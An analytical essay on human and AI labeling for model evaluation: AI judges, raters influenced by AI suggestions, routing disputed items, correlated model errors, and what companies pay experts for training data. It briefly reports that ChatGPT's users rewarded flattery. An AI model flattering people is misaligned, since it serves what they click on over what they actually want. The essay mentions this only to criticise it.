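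Arnal and colleagues call this an artifact. Their AI judge exaggerated differences, giving the best model 4.54 on the rubric, compared with 4.14 from people, and the worst 2.72, compared with 3.04. But the correlation they used depends only on the order of the answers, so stretching the scores can't by itself raise it. A simpler explanation is that the judge captured much of what the experts had in common and added less noise than a second expert would, as Goldberg's formulas did. Their stronger objection is that the judge doesn't reproduce the variety of the experts' opinions. Some of that variety is probably noise, and some comes from experienced people wanting different things.

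A website can't ask every user about every post before publishing it, so good predictions of users' answers are valuable. A model that learned each annotator's labels separately, as Guan's network did with doctors' grades, could estimate how many members of a targeted group would find a post offensive. That would preserve a minority's view better than a majority vote of three annotators.

A model's prediction can be more reliable than a hasty label. Suppose a calibrated model gives a 95% probability that a user would, on reflection, call a post harmless, but she marks it offensive. If she mislabels 10% of posts by mistake, the model is still probably right about her considered view, just as it would be if it disagreed with a 90% accurate labeler about a fact. We would check a disputed diagnosis with a better doctor or a biopsy, but we would check this label by asking the user again. If she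 understands the post and repeats her answer, the model was wrong.

For the same reason, a prediction shouldn't permanently replace a person's own answer when asking is possible. People change their minds, and a developer who stops collecting their labels won't notice. The model may also be relying on a shortcut, such as age or neighborhood, that fails for people who differ from others in their group. Some decisions also belong to people even when a model can predict what they will choose. For example, a perfect election forecast would not give the predicted winner the right to govern without a vote.

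### What people would want if they knew more

A model might also do better than a person's label by serving what the person would want if informed. A patient with knee pain wants relief, and her report of pain sets that target. But she may be mistaken about whether an operation would bring relief, which is a question of fact, and a model may eventually predict this better than she or her surgeon can. The knee researchers calculated that using their model's score in place of the radiologists' grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for joint replacement from 11% to 22%. They called this analysis speculative, and no trial has shown that the additional patients would benefit. If one did, a patient who had refused surgery because her X-ray looked mild might well reconsider.

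The case for this approach is strongest when the label rests on an error the person would want corrected. Someone who prefers an answer because they believe its false claims is not expressing a preference for falsehoods. Following such labels literally favors what people clicked on over what they were trying to get, as happened when ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery.

Nobody can observe what a person would want if informed. Whoever decides which facts are relevant and how much reflection is enough can strongly influence the answer. A company could describe almost any product decision as what its users would want if they understood it. Even well-informed people may still disagree, for example about whether a less painful knee is worth months of recovery.

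Developers can partly test such claims by giving a sample of people the missing information and asking them again. If most of them change their labels in the direction the model predicted, the model's prediction probably reflected their aims better than their first labels did. If most keep their labels, the developer has no evidence from the test that better-informed people would choose differently. The test can mislead if a persuasive model writes the explanation, because people may change their labels without becoming better informed.

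## Human graders working with AI help

Reading a model's comments before labeling may inform a grader or only persuade them. If the model is more accurate than the grader, its comments could make the label useful again by pointing out an error the grader would never have found alone. But if graders adopt the model's answer without checking it, their labels give the developer no information beyond that answer.

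### Notes and critiques

The judges who marked competition proofs for Dekoninck and colleagues began without help. After several hundred proofs, the team gave them notes from OpenAI's o4-mini that summarized each proof and listed possible gaps, but told the model not to give a verdict. The judges reported that the notes made them faster and better at finding errors.

To check whether the notes biased the judges toward o4-mini's views, the team compared how often the judges' verdicts matched the model's own before and after the notes appeared. Agreement did not change significantly.

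That rules out only a large effect. Suppose o4-mini is right about 85% of proofs and a judge about 95%, and they agree on 81.5%. If the judges then copied the model's verdict on one proof in six, agreement would rise by only about 3 points, because they would have agreed on most of those proofs anyway. With 500 proofs before the change and 4,500 after, a rise would have to be at least about 3.6 points to be statistically significant.

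*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to help reviewers by criticizing code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used RLHF to train the model to write critiques that ranked highly. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had missed it, even if they could not have found the bug themselves.

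Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and secondly to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

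Other contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were much more complete than critiques written by people alone, but no more complete than the model's. Editing helped mainly by removing imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. The edited critiques contained fewer of these than the model's, but more than critiques written by people alone.

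CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that contractors had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings in only 6% of cases. The comparison exaggerates how much the critiques improved people's judgment, because the 24% covers only answers that the model had flagged. Confident critiques may also have persuaded some contractors that sound answers were faulty.

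### Evidence without a verdict

CriticGPT's human partners did not help it find more bugs. A later Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), got better results from people and AI together than from either alone by asking people only about items the AI was unsure about. The items were 1,918 sentences taken from answers by Google's Gemini, and high-quality human raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common answer, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that answer.

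Online workers then judged the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with raters deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with raters who saw its evidence deciding the 280 | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People did worse on the uncertain sentences than on the whole set, but the AI's accuracy fell much further. People were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on these sentences, which made up 15% of the set, so using human labels for them raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. The gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences, since the researchers chose a cutoff that worked especially well on this set.

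Jain and colleagues showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and found that the kind of help greatly affected accuracy. Where the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were up to 86% accurate, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. Where the verdict was wrong, seeing it made raters significantly less accurate. Raters who saw only search results and selected quotations were 79.3% accurate where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, they did no worse than raters without help (64.0% against 61.5%).

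Some of the final rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice. The unaided ratings came from the first round, while the raters who saw evidence worked in a later round and could have taken part before. In a third round, unaided raters averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first. Combining their majority votes with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then, showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

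### Labels that move toward the AI's suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how AI suggestions affect people's choices on a task with less clear-cut answers. They recruited 410 online workers to tag quotations from community conversations. The main set had 200 quotations from New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 20 possible tags. Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or by Llama 3.1, an open model.

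The overlap between the majority's tags and GPT-4's was 40% when workers saw no suggestions and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, depending on how the screen displayed them. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Most groups that saw suggestions felt more confident.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of human tags. The average F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.47 against the unassisted tags and 0.79 against the assisted ones. For the tag "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships", it rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The assisted tags also gave a different picture of the community, with 19 quotations tagged as "Basing decisions on data" instead of 4.

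The assisted tags may be better in some ways. A person choosing among 20 tags can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may remind them of it. But the higher score isn't evidence that the tags improved, because bad suggestions would also have raised it if people had followed them.

Suppose a labeler copies the model's answer on a share *c* of items and judges the rest independently. If the labeler's own judgments match the model on a share *g*, then

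measured accuracy = *c* + (1 − *c*)*g*.

When a labeler copies some of a model's answers, the model's mistakes enter the labels, and it can outscore a much better model. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a yes/no task and a labeler working alone is right 90% of the time. The model would score 66% against the unassisted labels. If the labeler copies the model's answer on half the questions, its score rises to 83%, but the labels are then only 80% accurate. A rival model that is right 95% of the time and makes independent errors would score 77% against the same assisted labels.

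### Experts who reconsider

Experts change their answers too. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts, mostly computer scientists with doctorates, to mark irrelevant passages in AI-written research reports. The reports answered either questions the experts had picked as close to their field or questions they had written themselves on topics they knew very well. An AI judge marked the same reports.

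The researchers then chose 20 reports with especially large disagreements and showed the experts 151 disputed passages, with the AI's reasoning where it was available. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the AI's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time, whether or not they had written the question. But they switched to the AI's answer significantly more often when the topic was further from their specialty (*p* = 0.004). They were more likely to call the difference subjective on questions they had written.

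Nobody established which answers were right, so some of the switches may have corrected mistakes. Someone who knows less about a topic can learn more from a good explanation but is less able to recognize a bad one. The *p*-value probably overstates the evidence, because it was calculated as if the 151 decisions were independent, when only five people made them.

### Raters who secretly use AI

Developers can choose what AI help to show raters, but raters can also consult a chatbot without permission. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation published by the news site 404 Media in September, draws on internal documents and conversations with three contractors working on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of them said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and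 shared what they presented as a termination letter. Another said that "tons" of people had been caught, but Cox gives no count, so we don't know what share of the ratings came from AI.

According to one document, the people who review contractors' work should not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look instead for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Most of these clues appear only in written comments. A rater leaves almost no trace if they ask a chatbot which of two answers is better, wait a few minutes and click on the one it chose. Mercor, which hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

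Cox also spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst. Random choices add noise to the labels, while graders who copy the same chatbot bias them by repeating its mistakes.

Copying also means that a developer learns less when a labeler agrees with the model. In the earlier example of a model that is 95% sure of its answer, agreement from an independent labeler who is 90% accurate raised the probability that the answer was right to 0.994. Suppose the labeler secretly copies the model half the time. They then agree with 95% of its right answers and 55% of its wrong ones. Agreement is now only 1.7 times as likely when the model is right, instead of nine times, and raises the probability to just 0.970. A disagreement is still as informative as before, since a labeler who is copying never disagrees, but disagreements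 are half as common.

If raters copy from a different chatbot, their labels add some information. But the developer could have asked that chatbot directly for much less money, and would then have known not to count its answer as several human opinions. The Dawid–Skene model would also tend to overestimate these raters' accuracy, as it does with other annotators who make the same mistakes.

### Sending people only the disputed items

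Developers can save human effort by having several models label every item and sending people only the items the models disagree on. This is a form of routing, like Jain's method, which used one model's confidence.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) shows that models tend to disagree about the same texts that people do. The three researchers and 13 models classified 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies. The researchers measured the models' disagreement on a text as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answered "yes". This is 0 when all the models agree, 0.14 when one of the 13 dissents, 0.26 when two do, and 0.5 for an even split. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed with each other most, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where the researchers were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where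 they were divided.

These disputed texts can reveal vague instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the rules for one study, agreement among the three people rose from a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. But routing disputed texts to people also gives them the items they label least reliably. Routing improves the final labels only if people are more accurate than the models on those items, as Jain's raters were.

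Routing cannot catch an error that all the models make. Suppose three models, each 95% accurate, answer 10,000 yes/no questions. The table compares a case in which all their errors are independent with one in which all three models are wrong on the same 3% of the questions and make their other errors independently.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors on 3% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sent to people | 1,425 | about 590 |
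| Wrong answers that people never see | about 1 | about 300 |

When models make the same errors, they disagree less often, so routing seems to require less human work. Even if people answered every disputed question correctly, the final labels would be only 97% accurate.

Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that were individually accurate, and between models from the same developer. Routing may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By a standard formula, *n* judges with an error correlation of *r* provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges, or about 3.5 in this case. Adding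 more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

Using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster "decision models" at grading answers. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the main decision model, so passing items from one kind of judge to the other gained little. Some of these errors may have come from unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that AI models agreed more with each other than with human labels. That alone doesn't show whether the models or the human labels were right, but a system that sent people only the items on which models disagreed would have missed those where the models agreed with each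 other and not with the human labels.

### Working rules

Developers should record a person's judgment before showing them the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which deciding first reduced people's overreliance on AI advice. Developers also get an unassisted label and can measure how often each person switches after seeing the AI's answer. When an AI checks existing labels, it also makes sense to have it judge each item before it sees the label. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found that showing AI judges a wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections and flipped about 10% of correct judgments. Telling the judges to disregard the label did not reduce the overall effect.

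After recording a rater's first answer, developers can show the rater evidence or possible faults without the AI's verdict. They should retest this help as raters gain experience, because Jain's raters eventually stopped benefiting from it.

Labels used to test a model should come from people who have not seen that model's output on the same items. Dekoninck and colleagues followed this rule by withholding o4-mini's notes from the judges when o4-mini was choosing the best of several proofs. If most labelers need help, the developer can set aside a random sample of items for people to label without it. This sample needs the best labelers and plenty of time, because hurried labelers would make the errors that the help was meant to prevent.

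It is harder to prevent raters from secretly copying a chatbot's answers. A developer could plant items on which popular chatbots are known to give the same wrong answer, then check which raters give it too. Honest raters will also make some of these mistakes, so the developer would first have to measure how often raters make them under supervision.

With routing, people should also check a random sample of the items on which all the models agree. In the example with shared errors, 200 of these items would include about six wrong answers. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would probably catch five or six of them but also object to about 19 correct answers. A more careful annotator should therefore examine each objection before anyone changes a label.

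## What expert feedback is worth and what it costs

Experts charge for every review, so a developer has to decide which reviews to buy. A label is worth the expected gain from the decisions it changes. Once a model is good enough, a single judgment from a competent expert can be worthless because it doesn't change any decision. AI companies still pay experts hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

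### The value of one label

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions correctly 95% of the time and each wrong answer costs $1,000. Suppose also that experts' errors are independent of the model's and of each other's. Without experts, errors cost an average of $50 per question.

An expert who is 97% accurate disagrees with the model on 7.7% of questions, made up of 4.85% where the expert is right and 2.85% where the model is right. Siding with the expert therefore avoids errors on a net 2% of questions, which makes the label worth $20. All of that value comes from the disagreements, because the label doesn't change the decision when the expert and the model agree.

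An expert who is 90% accurate contradicts the model on 14% of questions. As in the earlier example with the same accuracies, one such disagreement isn't enough to overturn the model's answer, so a single expert's label is worth nothing alone. Two such experts are worth hiring together if the developer overrules the model only when both disagree with it. This corrects 4.05% of all answers and makes another 0.95% wrong, raising accuracy to 98.1%, a gain of $31 per question or $15.50 per label. Asking the second expert only when the first disagrees with the model gives the same accuracy with an average of 1.14 labels per question, so each label is worth about $27.

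If the two experts always make the same mistakes, the second adds no information and the value returns to zero. The pair already loses all its value once the experts are wrong together on more than about 4.4% of questions, which is when they share a little under half of their errors.

The table shows how the value of each label falls as the model improves. In the columns for pairs, both experts label every question.

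| Model's accuracy | One 97% expert | Each of two 97% experts | One 90% expert | Each of two 90% experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $70 | $46.60 | $0 | $36 |
| 95% | $20 | $23.10 | $0 | $15.50 |
| 98% | $0 | $9 | $0 | $3.20 |
| 99% | $0 | $4.30 | $0 | $0 |

These figures use the same model accuracy for every question, but models are much less reliable on some questions than on others. Suppose the model is 99% accurate on four-fifths of the questions and 79% accurate on the rest, which averages 95%. The 90% expert is worth nothing on the easy questions but $110 per label on the hard ones, provided the expert is still 90% accurate there. Experts usually do worse on hard questions too, although a majority vote of Jain's raters still beat the AI on sentences where the AI had low confidence.

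A label's value also rises in proportion to the cost of an error. If a label from a 97% accurate lawyer is worth $20 when an error costs $1,000, it is worth $2,000 when an error costs $100,000. At $400 an hour, those amounts would pay for three minutes and five hours of the lawyer's time.

### What companies pay

In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists, and up to $120 for software engineers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) takes these rates from Bloomberg's reporting. The article also reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

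Mercor, one of the largest companies in this market, recruits professionals and sells their work to AI developers. The Information reported on its finances in July from a company document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes that report. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $614 million, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build large general-purpose models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $410 million for the half-year.

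Most Mercor contractors must be working short hours or earning far less than the top advertised rate of $400 an hour. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $930 a week each, which someone on $400 an hour would earn in less than two and a half hours.

In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). That was double its October 2025 valuation and about ten times its annualized revenue in June. The valuation reflects what investors expect Mercor to earn, which could differ greatly from what its data are worth to a laboratory. The chipmaker Nvidia, one of the investors, is also a customer and reportedly paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in a single quarter for data from experts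 in law, finance and science (金融界, 2026, *数据标注商Mercor估值飙升至200亿美元 英伟达(NVDA.US)或参投以加码开源AI*).

Mercor's revenue could fall quickly because it has so few large customers. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has already lost Meta's business after a security breach.

### What the money buys

In the early years of RLHF, companies mostly bought ratings. In *The Competitive Moat Is Still Human*, Esposito (2026) calls this arrangement "reactive" because people could only respond to what a model had already produced. Esposito is chief economist at micro1, another company that sells expert data.

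Much of the work now goes into materials that developers can reuse. The change began with programming, where a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn by trial and error. No program can check a financial analysis or an advertisement so directly, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what a good one contains. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language account of interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes the resulting jobs. Some people write rubrics, much as physicians did for HealthBench, and others grade the rubrics. Others write ideal answers or explain their reasoning step by step in the style of a chatbot's written reasoning.

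Laboratories sometimes want only tasks that their models fail. Mercor's workers call these "stumpers" and find them hard to write because the models' weaknesses are difficult to predict. A model may answer advanced physics questions but tell a traveler to change between two train lines that don't connect.

The most elaborate projects simulate a whole workplace. A team of lawyers, bankers or consultants receives email accounts and calendars for an invented company, then produces a hundred or more documents about a business matter, such as a mining company's possible move into data centers. A second team uses the documents to write tasks that a model working inside the simulated company fails, then writes rubrics and ideal answers for them. Mercor expanded this side of its business in July by buying Deeptune, a start-up in which its chief executive had invested. Deeptune's staff had spent two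 years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practice in, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

Employment is unstable for these workers. One writer, called Katya in the account, joined a rubric project that managers paused after two days and canceled a few days later. A later project was almost the same but paid $8 an hour less, and she had to both write the rubric and beat the model in the time previously allowed for the rubric alone. Another worker's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Nearly everyone interviewed described similar increases in demands and declines in pay. Workers under this pressure are tempted to use chatbots secretly, which can lower the quality of the data.

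### Twelve accountants

Mercor has published evidence that models now outperform some of the professionals it recruits. For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), the company hired 12 licensed accountants, whom it calls junior, with an average of five and a half years' experience. Each worked through four scenarios about closing a company's books at the end of the month. They had to find the right figures in a set of files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

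The accountants scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, had scored close to zero on the same tasks, and o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025. Claude cost $0.21 for each rubric criterion it met, compared with $10.35 for an accountant.

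Mercor planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but dropped the plan because the models did so well alone that there was no room for improvement. Mercor sells tests and training data, so it gains if companies conclude that AI agents are ready for accounting and need testing. The AI laboratories it supplies may also have trained their models on similar tasks.

The tasks favored the models. Their authors designed the original versions to make models fail and filled them with requirements that are easy to overlook. Because one missed figure could make several later answers wrong, the authors expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The participants also had no colleagues to consult and no knowledge of the company. The study is good evidence that models are better at careful searching and calculation under written instructions. Barton warns against concluding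 that accountants are replaceable, because the tasks left out work such as talking to clients and finding out what they need.

An accountant who scores 37% on such a task can add little by checking a model that scores 100%. But experts also wrote the tasks and the standard that the models met. Barton says many experts may now spend tens of hours together building one such task. A team with a week can therefore supply valuable labels even in a profession where the labels one person produces alone in two hours can be nearly worthless.

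### Why prices have held up

Experts' pay may not fall even if the value of their labels drops to zero as a model improves, partly because their hourly rate depends on what they can earn elsewhere. A lawyer who can bill clients $400 an hour won't rate chatbot answers for $20, however little the ratings are worth. A laboratory stops buying labels that are worth less than they cost, so the advertisements that remain are for work it still wants. An advertised rate of $400 therefore suggests that some legal work is worth at least that much to a buyer, but it doesn't show how many hours the buyer wants.

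Laboratories also concentrate their spending on work where experts can still help. They ask for tasks that models fail, which are like the hard questions in the earlier example, where a label from a 90% accurate expert was worth $110 instead of nothing.

Expert work that can be reused, such as a test or a rubric, can be worth far more than a label on one item. Suppose a company will make a million decisions with one of two models, which are 95% and 96% accurate, and each error costs $1,000. Choosing the better model saves $10 million. A test that raises the chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 90% is therefore worth $4 million on average, far more than the $100,000 experts might charge to write it. A rubric can be similarly valuable in training, because a developer can use it to score thousands of answers.

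Laboratories may also be overpaying. Outsiders can't see how much a batch of expert data improves a model, and a laboratory may buy data mainly because its rivals do. The evidence that prices have held up is limited, because advertised rates are often maximums, the mix of work keeps changing, and workers describe pay falling from one project to the next.

### How many human labels an AI judge can save

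Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that having an AI judge grade most of a model's answers does little to cut the cost of testing when the judge is no better than the model being tested.

In their analysis, the developer wants to know how often a new model is right. It has trusted human labels for a random sample of the model's answers and an AI judge's verdicts on many more. It can use the sample to correct the judge's average verdict, much as Koomullil corrected the totals for research grants. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of

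1 / (1 − ρ²).

Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model, ρ² is at most 0.5. The factor is then at most 2, so using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

An example shows why even an accurate judge helps so little. Suppose a model gives 50 wrong answers out of 1,000. The judge catches all 50, and its only mistakes are to reject 50 right answers. Half of the 100 answers it rejects are therefore right, and ρ² is 0.47. To measure the model's accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point, the developer needs about 250 human labels with the judge's help, instead of 475 without it.

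In tests on two benchmarks, the saving in labels was less than a factor of 2, and often far less, except when strong judges graded a much weaker model. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used. The limit is higher if the judge is better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the labels needed by up to a factor of 4. Larger savings are therefore possible when checking an answer is easier than producing it.

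The proof assumes the human labels are correct. If they come from experts who are less accurate than the model, the correction moves the estimate toward the model's rate of agreement with those experts. Buying more of their labels doesn't remove this error. To find the model's true accuracy, the developer would need to know how often the experts are wrong, and measuring that requires a more accurate source.

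Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to any flawed evaluator, including crowdworkers. It must then also apply to experts whom the model outperforms. Even an unlimited supply of their labels could reduce the number of true labels a developer needs by at most half. The theorem therefore gives developers little reason to keep paying ordinary experts, but it does support paying for something more accurate than the model, such as a biopsy, a computer-checked proof or a panel with plenty of time.

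### Value falling field by field

Some of this evidence suggests that expert labels will lose their value in one field after another. In the earlier table, a single expert's label becomes worthless once the model is as accurate as the expert, and labels from pairs of experts lose most of their value soon afterward. This can happen quickly, as on the accounting tasks, where models went from almost no correct work to perfect scores in about two years.

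Experts may speed up the decline in demand for their work by doing it well. Once a rubric or a simulated office exists, a developer can train many models with it without paying the experts who built it again. Models can also do some of the writing, as GPT-5.5 did when it adapted HealthBench's criteria for Japan. Nvidia is spending more on experts but reportedly still relies heavily on AI-generated data. Some researchers expect simulated workplaces to replace human feedback for certain tasks, because software can check whether an agent has completed them.

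Mercor's forecasts leave a smaller share of revenue for experts. According to 茄子's summary, the company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with about 67 cents now. Their total pay could still rise if revenue grew fast enough.

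This forecast is most convincing for factual labels in fields where models have passed the best available experts, but Mercor's 12 accountants were not among them. It hardly applies to a customer's own preferences, which a stranger can't supply, however well informed.

### Remaining judgments becoming scarcer and dearer

The opposite forecast starts from the fact that a test question can separate two models only if one of them gets it wrong. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express a question's power to do this as

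φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*),

where θ is the question's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because models all pass a question that is much too easy and all fail one that is much too hard. The last term, *z*, measures how far the question has leaked into training data or become a target for developers. As *c* rises, old questions lose their power and someone has to write harder ones. Few people know a subject well enough to do this and also understand how models fail, so Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of replacing questions to rise faster and faster.

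Test questions quickly stop being useful, as the mathematics questions collected in Leipzig did within months. Some tests also need fresh human work for every new model. Arnal and colleagues warn that adding models to their test of business decisions becomes impractical as they lose access to the experts who graded the first models, because new graders would give different scores.

Much work has no good test yet. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks that make up American occupations. The count includes only public benchmarks that test AI agents and that models haven't yet mastered, so it leaves out companies' private tests. Foody expects demand to come increasingly from ordinary businesses, because an agent has to follow each company's own procedures and standards. Mercor has told investors that laboratories will provide less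 than a third of its revenue by 2030. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is also planning an Asian office to win customers, including Chinese model developers.

Checking could become more valuable overall even as each label is worth less. If a model improves from 95% to 99% accuracy, labels from two 97%-accurate experts fall in value from $23.10 to about $4.30. If companies then trust the model with 100 times as many decisions, checking all of those decisions would be worth about 18 times as much as before.

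Many people who make this argument sell expert work. Foody runs Mercor. Esposito works for micro1, which also supplied the pay data for his paper with Zhang, a researcher at Harvard. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI will always need human evaluation, auditing and handling of exceptions. Ali Ansari, micro1's founder and chief executive, wrote it with Esposito, Zhang and Ava Fitoussy of the University of California, Berkeley.

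They could be right despite their financial interest, but the evidence for rising prices is weak. The more than 1,000 professionals in the pay data earned an average of 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the hardest tasks and rarest credentials earned 35% to 50% more, while those doing routine tasks earned almost no premium. These figures show that difficult work pays better than easy work, but not that its price is rising. They may also overstate the premium, because professionals who can earn more elsewhere have little reason to join the platform. The same applies to micro1's statement that its lawyers earn about 20% more than in traditional law-firm jobs.

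Esposito and Zhang's model assumes that the cost of hard questions rises rapidly, so it can't be used as evidence that it does. Their formula also doesn't require a person to write the questions. If models become better than people at writing and checking them, laboratories could pay for computing time instead. The many errors in FrontierMath suggest that there may also come a point where no fee is high enough to get a sound question from an expert.

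Both forecasts could be right, since routine rating work could disappear while a few specialists charge more than ever. Determining which forecast holds in a given field would require pay records for the same kind of task from before and after models outperformed the field's experts.
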